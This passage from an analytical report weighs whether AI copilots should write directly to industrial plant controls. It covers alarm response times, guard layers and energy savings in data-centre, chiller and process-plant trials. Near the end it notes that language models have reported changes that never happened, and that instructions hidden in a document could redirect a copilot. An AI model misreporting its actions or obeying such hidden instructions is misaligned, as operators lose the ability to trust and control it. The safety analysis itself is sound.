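The operator also has to stay in practice. The loss of manual skill that CISA and its partners warn about could be worse for beginners. Trainee water operators learn by doing routine tasks under an experienced colleague, and a copilot that took over those tasks would leave them with less to practise on. Bridges and colleagues expect plants to train operators in each critical alarm response and to test them periodically. These drills could preserve some of the skill, but a short-staffed plant doesn't have time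 for them.

Preparing a copilot to act takes engineers' time too. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) consider preparing plant knowledge the most demanding part of deployment. Engineers have to collect the diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and known faults, put them into a consistent form, and review whatever is critical to safety. The paper treats this as work done once for each plant, but a site short of control engineers would have to do it before seeing any savings.

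### How much time does a decision allow?

The times in this table are typical, and individual plants differ.

| Decision | Time available | What handles it now | Could a language model keep up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety trip | Fractions of a second to seconds | Safety instrumented system | No |
| Basic control loop | Often seconds or less | Conventional controller | Usually not |
| Response to an alarm | About 5 to 30 minutes | Operator | Usually |
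| Setpoint change | Minutes to hours | Operator or advanced process control | Yes |

Plants already automate the first two, and according to HSE's *Control systems*, automatic control normally extends to start-up, shutdown and disturbances.

A language model can produce a single answer quickly. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), a telecoms survey, gives response times from 200 milliseconds to several seconds for models with 30 to 70 billion parameters on one high-end GPU. In *LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025), a local model turned commands for an industrial robot into code in under 1.5 seconds on average for most of the 50 test commands. But a decision about a plant fault can require several answers and a simulation. In the OperAItor experiments, the average time ranged from 8 seconds to nearly 7 minutes.

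Operators are slower than a copilot would be, though not always by much. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) allows an average of ten minutes for an operator to assess an alarm, take action and see the reading start to recover. Part of that time is spent waiting for the process to respond, and a copilot would have to wait just as long.

Guidance on safety alarms therefore sets a minimum time that an operator must have to respond. Bridges and colleagues call for more than 5 minutes if she can deal with the problem from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go out into the plant. If she has less than 15 minutes, they also call for a calculation showing that she can respond in time. The Petro Solutions gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for a response from the control room.

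Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, use a stricter minimum of 20 to 30 minutes, from a 2007 guideline by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. EEMUA (2024) has since published a new edition, so that figure may be out of date. Akintoye and Harrow estimate the time available from how quickly the process is moving:

time available = (dangerous value − alarm value) / rate of change

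If the tank becomes dangerous at 95 °C and is heating by 0.5 °C a minute, an operator who hears the alarm at 80 °C has 15 / 0.5 = 30 minutes. Bridges and colleagues would usually allow her no more than half of that, but 15 minutes is still enough. If the tank is heating by 2 °C a minute, it becomes dangerous in 7.5 minutes, and half of that is less than 4 minutes, which is too short. A copilot that needed 30 seconds could still act in time, but so could the trip at 90 °C, which works whatever the cause of the heating.

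Real plants can allow less time to respond than the tank did. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults around a distillation column, including one in which a gas compressor overheated because the condenser upstream had lost its refrigerant. All three left far less than 20 minutes to respond, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an operator's response to an alarm couldn't count as effective protection. Plants usually handle faults this fast with conventional trips, which don't depend on a correct diagnosis.

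### An earlier warning may save more time than write access

Honeywell says its Experion Operations Assistant predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in pilots whose partners included Chevron and TotalEnergies. With that warning, an operator who would have had 10 minutes to respond would have 15 to 20, which meets the 15-minute threshold used by Bridges and colleagues. If she is at her desk and agrees with the copilot's recommendation, letting the software enter the change might save another minute.

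Honeywell's announcement doesn't report how many warnings were false or how many alarms the software missed, but TotalEnergies has given more detail. *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (Control Global, 2025) reports that the software gave an average of 12 minutes' notice of five dips in steam pressure, so operators had time to shut down less important equipment and keep a steam-driven compressor running. Seven months later, Klein put the warning time at 10 to 18 minutes and said operators had acted on at least two alerts. The results are useful, but five events are too few to establish how reliable the warnings are.

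The refinery's engineers had identified 15 to 25 minutes of warning as a possible improvement. If the refinery always shuts down the same equipment in the same order, ordinary control logic could do it faster than a language model. If the right choice depends on what the plant is doing that day, an operator has good reason to use the extra minutes to think.

Another part of the pilot suggests a reason to keep the operator involved. A model that predicted the level in the coke drums was 75% accurate, but TotalEnergies dropped it because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions the model didn't include. An operator who knows about those conditions can ignore a bad prediction, while software that acted on it might have switched drums at the wrong time.

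### Alarm floods, remote sites and night shifts

During an alarm flood, usually defined as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, gives actual peaks of 180 in petrochemicals and 350 in power. Handling 180 alarms separately, at ten minutes each, would take one person 30 hours. Many of them share a cause, so a copilot that finds the cause could help a great deal without touching the controls. Plants can also remove alarms that repeat needlessly, which the IChemE Safety Centre recommends as a starting point.

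Write access would help if the operator had several separate problems at once. A copilot could reduce the feed to one unit while she dealt with a failed pump in another. But during an alarm flood, the plant is furthest from normal and she has the least time to check what the copilot is doing. It would be safer to limit the copilot to a few actions that engineers had approved for that situation.

The case for write access is stronger at unattended sites. If a pumping station develops a fault at night and the nearest technician is two hours away, a copilot that takes five minutes to lower a setpoint would act long before the technician arrived. The advantage is smaller if an operator elsewhere is watching the station and can change the setpoint remotely. If the communication link fails, the operator can no longer do that, but a copilot running on site could. *When control meets large language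 models* (2026) lists network failures among the risks of relying on a commercial model over the internet, and Vyas and colleagues note that local models reason less well for the same cost. The site would still need conventional controls that could run it safely without the copilot.

Write access could help somewhat at a plant with one operator on the night shift. If a heated tank's temperature starts to drift while she is outside unloading a tanker, a copilot allowed to make changes within a narrow range could hold it steady until she gets back. Advanced process control can do the same for faults that engineers have anticipated. A copilot would be more useful for faults they haven't anticipated, but they can't test its response to those in advance.

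### The argument from faults nobody planned for

Vyas, Gill and colleagues base their case for language-model agents on these unplanned faults. Conventional fault handling responds reliably to faults engineers anticipated when they designed the plant, but it has no recovery ready for the rest. The safety system protects people by shutting the plant down, so today operators have to find a way to keep it running by piecing together alarms, procedures, diagrams and trends before it trips. A language model can use the same material to propose a recovery, and other software can check the proposal and carry it out.

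They say the model itself "never holds execution authority". But that authority passes to a validator that is a program or a simulation, not a person, so the system is still a closed loop with a guard layer.

Under the prices assumed in OperAItor, the 18 plant stops without an agent cost $399,000 compared with fault-free operation. With checks on the agent's commands, three of the four models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that, or roughly half to two-thirds. Operators also make mistakes. *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer*, a white paper from the consultancy exida, assumes in its worked example that an operator fails to respond correctly and in time on one occasion in five.

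The main weakness in this evidence is that Vyas and Mercangöz compared the agents with a simulated plant in which nobody responded to the faults. That comparison is fair for a pumping station that is unstaffed at night, but it exaggerates the benefit for a staffed control room, where an operator would have started the spare pump in at least some of the scenarios. Bridges and colleagues also value operators for recognising false alarms, which prevents needless shutdowns.

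Vyas and colleagues accept that some plants don't need such an agent, including those where fixed rules already cover the problem or the range of possible faults is narrow. That excludes many simple remote sites, which are the most likely to be unstaffed. To test whether write access helps at a complicated plant with operators on shift, researchers would need to give the same recommendations to an agent that can act and to an operator who has to carry them out, then count how many shutdowns each prevents.

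## Do the claimed efficiency gains depend on letting the model write?

The claimed efficiency gains depend only partly on letting the model write to the controls. Closed-loop AI has cut energy use in data centres, large buildings and process plants, but the most famous saving, a 40% cut in cooling energy at a Google data centre, came from a system that advised people. Write access adds most when the best settings change faster than operators can enter them, or when operators are too busy to follow the advice.

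None of the systems behind these savings was a language model. Most used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions best achieve a goal, such as minimizing energy use. They output numbers within limits that engineers had set, which makes them closer to advanced process control than to a copilot.

### Google's move from advice to direct control

A data centre's pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect one another, so the most efficient combination of settings is hard to find by hand. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted how efficiently the site would use energy. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the software could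 check its recommendations against the site's operating limits. The team turned the recommendations on and off at a live data centre and reported that cooling used 40% less energy when they were on.

The networks' measure of efficiency was power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = energy used by the whole building / energy used by the computers

A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead at all. Evans and Gao say that the 40% cut in cooling energy reduced the overhead by 15%. If a site started with a PUE of 1.12, its overhead would fall from 0.12 to 0.102, and its total energy use by 1.6%, which is still a lot of electricity at a large data centre. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports the 15% as an improvement in PUE itself. That would give this site a PUE of 0.95, which is impossible because the whole building would use less energy than the computers inside it.

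Data centre managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned from the advice, for example to spread the cooling load across more equipment. But following it took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

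Google therefore let the software control the cooling directly at several data centres. Every five minutes, a program in Google's cloud reads the sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, discards low-confidence actions, and sends the best permitted one to the site. The local control system checks that action against its own limits before applying it. Control returns to conventional rules if something goes wrong, and operators can take over at any time. Google kept the software within a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety.

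Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the increase in training data, from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. But the seasons also changed over those months, so the weather may explain part of the improvement.

It is hard to tell how well the system works now. Data Centre Magazine describes it in the present tense but repeats the 2016 figures. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says the industry still refers to that result nearly a decade later, and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.

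### A fairer test in two buildings

The best evidence comes from a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes tests of their software on two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

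Every five minutes, the software took in 50 measurements and considered about 100,000 combinations of settings, all within fixed limits on the actions. Several neural networks, trained from different random starting points, predicted the energy use and other effects of each combination. The software used the networks' disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and kept a combination only if it passed this test:

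predicted value + α × disagreement ≤ limit

Here α sets how much weight the software gives to disagreement between the networks. Suppose the water must stay below 8 °C, the networks predict 7.5 °C with a disagreement of 0.3, and α is 2. The result is 7.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 8.1 °C, so the software rejects the combination even though the prediction is within the limit. From the remaining combinations, it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, again allowing for uncertainty. Occasionally it picked a less certain one to learn from it. The building's own control system then ran its safety checks and could change the action before passing it on.

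For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between the software and Trane's rule-based controller. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The software used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as the campus and the second as the mixed-use building, and notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

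These smaller percentages are more convincing than Google's 40% because the baseline was stronger. Trane's controller was already automatic, and the project team had tuned it before the test. Luo and colleagues think the savings would be larger at an average chiller plant.

The saving came from choosing better settings rather than from write access itself, which both controllers had. Changing the settings more often may also have helped, since many of the rule-based controller's settings had stayed the same throughout the historical data. One better choice was to make the water that cools the chillers colder than usual. The cooling towers used more power as a result, but the chillers saved more than the towers added.

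Setting the limits was a large part of the work. The researchers agreed 59 constraints on the software's actions with Trane and the facility managers, and 24 on the resulting readings. Some combinations of constraints left no permitted action. The software could guarantee that its actions stayed within the limits, but it had to rely on predictions to keep the readings within theirs. It did this about as well as the rule-based controller, which also broke some of the constraints on readings. That is acceptable for comfort in a shopping centre, but the operators of a chemical plant would want a separate safety system as a backup.

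Google's data-centre system wasn't a language model, but it may have used reinforcement learning. The survey doesn't count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because the public evidence doesn't rule out a more conventional predictive controller. Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to Google's, which makes reinforcement learning more likely but doesn't confirm it.

### A distillation column and a gas plant

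Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, has applied the same general approach to process plants. In a trial with the chemical company JSR, reinforcement-learning software ran part of a distillation column for 35 days (Yokogawa, 2022). The software moved valves directly instead of only changing setpoints. It had to maintain the liquid level and product quality while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators had been doing this by hand, around the clock, because neither PID control nor advanced process control could handle sudden changes in the weather.

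The project lasted a year and a half, and the preparation took much longer than the trial. The software first learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design. The companies then tested it on past data, including periods with problems, and on live data, with veteran operators judging whether its instructions were satisfactory. It controlled the real column only after these tests, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for what to do if the AI failed. A plant could test a copilot the same way, by having operators judge its advice before allowing it to change the controls.

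The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the software in 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports almost a year of control without problems, although outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the model was not replaced after the maintenance work. It also reports 40% less steam use than under manual control but, according to a footnote, this covers only the steam that the plant had used to hold the liquid level. If that was, hypothetically, a quarter of the column's steam, the column as a whole would have saved 10%.

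Almost a year is a long trial, but it gives little evidence about rare failures. By the 3/n rule, 8,000 trouble-free hours put the failure rate below about one in 2,700 hours, or one every 16 weeks. That is far from demonstrating HSE's one in 100,000 hours, so the plant still needs its interlocks even though the software has performed well.

A larger deployment followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit uses a liquid called amine, which the plant cleans with steam and reuses. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less power use, and far fewer manual interventions. Aramco and Yokogawa were still evaluating the project in detail. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous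 control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, they trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them one part of the unit at a time, and left safety and interlock functions intact.

Yokogawa now sells this as an ordinary product. Its customer story about the ENEOS Materials column is titled *"A world's first" is now routine*. In November 2026 the company released a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), the AI runs inside the controller and operators supervise it like any other loop. That summary was machine-written and published unchecked, so a buyer should confirm the detail with Yokogawa.

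### What each saving is compared with

The percentages in this table measure different things, so they don't rank the systems.

| System | Reported saving | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google, advice (2016) | 40% of cooling energy | The same site with recommendations off |
| Google, direct control (2018) | 12%, rising to about 30%, of energy per unit of cooling | Performance before AI control |
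| Campus chiller plant | 9% of the plant's energy | A tuned automatic controller on alternate days |
| Mixed-use building | 13% of the plant's energy | The same kind of controller on alternate days |
| ENEOS Materials column | 40% of the steam for holding the liquid level | Manual control |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10–15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | Presumably the unit's earlier operation |

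The two Google rows can't be used to compare advice with direct control, because the conditions differed in other ways too. The 40% figure, for advice, comes from a test at one site. The 30% figure, for direct control, comes from several sites over many months, with the software held to a narrower range. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that direct control saved less.

The baseline for the second figure is also ambiguous. Gamble and Gao call it the period "before AI control", which could include the time when operators were following the AI's advice. If so, the 30% is a gain on top of advice and a strong argument for write access. Otherwise, the 30% includes the savings from that advice.

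The Japanese and Saudi results are more relevant to process plants than the cooling results because they come from more hazardous processes. But the companies that sold and bought the software reported these results themselves. The steam figure also compares AI with manual control, so it doesn't show how much of the gain any automatic controller would have achieved.

### How much of the gain needs write access?

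AI can save energy by making better decisions, by making them more often, and by carrying out good decisions that an operator would have ignored. Saving energy through better decisions doesn't require write access. If the copilot calculates that the heated tank should be at 68 °C, the steam bill is the same whether software or an operator enters the number. Whether the other two gains require write access depends on how the plant behaves and how busy the operator is.

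An invented example shows when frequency matters. Suppose the cheapest setpoint for the tank is 66 °C at midnight, rises steadily to 74 °C at noon, and falls back by the next midnight. Suppose too that the waste grows with the square of the distance from the cheapest setpoint, which is a reasonable approximation near an optimum. If every update is correct and the tank follows at once, the average squared distance is:

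(rate of drift × time between updates)² / 3

The drift is two-thirds of a degree an hour. A setpoint that stays at 70 °C has an average squared distance of 5.33, so the table uses that as its starting point.

| Time between updates | Average squared distance | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoint never changes | 5.33 | 0% |
| 4 hours | 2.37 | 56% |
| 2 hours | 0.59 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 0.15 | 97% |
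| 5 minutes | 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

An operator who follows hourly advice gets nearly all of the saving, and one who ignores every second recommendation still gets 89% of it. If perfect control would save $10,000 of steam a year, letting the model adjust the controls every five minutes, instead of advising the operator hourly, would save less than $300 more a year.

The answer changes if the cheapest setpoint moves from 66 to 74 °C in one hour instead of twelve. Updates every five minutes would then capture 97% of the saving, while hourly updates would on average do worse than leaving the tank at 70 °C, because each value would soon be out of date. The JSR column is probably closer to this case, because rain or snow could upset the process suddenly.

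Write access also saves the operator's time. A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day. If each took a minute to check and enter, they would take nearly five hours a day, which helps explain why Google's operators wanted to stop doing this. At that rate, even hourly advice would take 146 hours a year. For a slow process, that time may be worth more than the extra steam. With a confirm button, the operator would type less but would still have to check each decision.

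The value of overriding an operator's reluctance is harder to estimate. An operator may reject good advice because it looks strange. One of Google's data centre operators told Gamble and Gao he was amazed that the software had learned to make colder water than normal in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. A cautious operator might well have rejected that advice. But strange advice can also be wrong, and rejecting it then prevents a mistake. Google's operators also adopted some of the software's methods, so an operator who needs persuading the first time may not need it again.

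A plant could measure all this fairly cheaply using Luo and colleagues' alternating-day method. On some days the software would write its decisions directly to the controls, and on others the operator would receive the same decisions as advice. The plant would record which ones she accepted and how long she took, then compare energy use between the two sets of days under similar conditions. A third set of days, with advice only once an hour, would show how much the frequency of advice affects energy use.

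In the description of its own products, Yokogawa bases the AI's role on the task. The AI can move valves for jobs that conventional control can't automate, enter setpoints in place of an operator, or only suggest setpoints. Yokogawa says that suggesting setpoints evens out differences in operators' skill. The description doesn't give savings for the same job done in more than one of these ways.

### Why the record doesn't carry over to language models

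The chiller software had several features that people cite as reasons to keep copilots away from the controls. Nobody could read its neural networks as rules, it sometimes chose actions partly at random, and its developers retrained it every day. It still ran two real plants for three months each. An objection to all control changes by opaque or changeable software would therefore rule out this system too. The fixed limits, the checks by the local system and the fallback to conventional rules made those features tolerable, and a guard layer can provide the same protections for a language model.

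The chiller software saved energy because it had learned from that plant's data how each setting affected energy use, and could compare 100,000 options before choosing one. A language model that writes "68" has normally made no such comparison. Its training may have included a great deal about chillers in general, but the 9% and 13% savings depended on knowledge of these particular ones.

The risks also differ, because prompt injection threatens a language model but not a controller that reads only numbers. Each of the narrow systems also performed a single task, unlike a general-purpose copilot.

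A vendor that cites Google or Yokogawa to justify giving a copilot write access has good evidence for the limits around the model but almost none for the model itself. On the same evidence, a plant that wants the savings could more simply buy the narrow controller.

### Letting conventional software do the writing

A plant can also use both, with the language model helping people set goals and understand results while conventional software moves the setpoints. Suppose the tank's operator types, "We're short of steam tonight, but keep the tank above 67." The copilot turns this into two settings for the advanced process control software: a higher price on steam and a minimum temperature of 67 °C instead of 65 °C. She checks and confirms both. That software then adjusts the setpoint every few minutes until morning.

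This arrangement keeps the frequent writes that made write access valuable in the example, while the language model makes very few decisions. An operator can properly check three changes of goal in a shift, but not 288 setpoints a day. The agent in Rosenthal's distillation simulation also sat above a conventional controller, but it chose new targets every five minutes. Its poor results in steady running are a reason to change goals rarely.

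Letting the copilot set the optimiser's goals is still a form of write access, and a bad goal can do more damage than a bad setpoint. If the copilot entered a steam price ten times too high, the optimiser could hold every setpoint at the edge of its range all night, and each move would pass its checks. Engineers could reduce the risk by approving a short list of goals in advance and letting the copilot tighten limits but never widen them. Instructions hidden in a document could then, at worst, make the copilot select an approved goal at the wrong time.

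With such a short list, an operator could pick the goal from a menu without the language model. The copilot would have to be useful in other ways, such as answering her when she asks why the setpoint fell to 68 °C. It could base its answer on the optimiser's record of its predictions and limits. She would need to see that record too, since language models have reported changes that never happened.

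Emerson has announced something similar for engineers and planners, though not for the control loop. According to a release printed in Processing Magazine, *Emerson advances industrial AI platform with new agentic capabilities* (2026), a language model helps users work with process simulation software and a refinery planning program. The conventional programs do the calculations, and Emerson expects customers to validate the results and act on them. Crude oil purchases and maintenance shutdown plans don't change every five minutes, so these customers lose little by acting on the advice themselves.

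In the chiller project, facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down all their rules in a form that software could use. The copilot's language model could also draft those rules from conversations and manuals, and an ordinary program could check whether the rules left the controller any permitted action. Engineers would still have to approve each limit before the controller used it.
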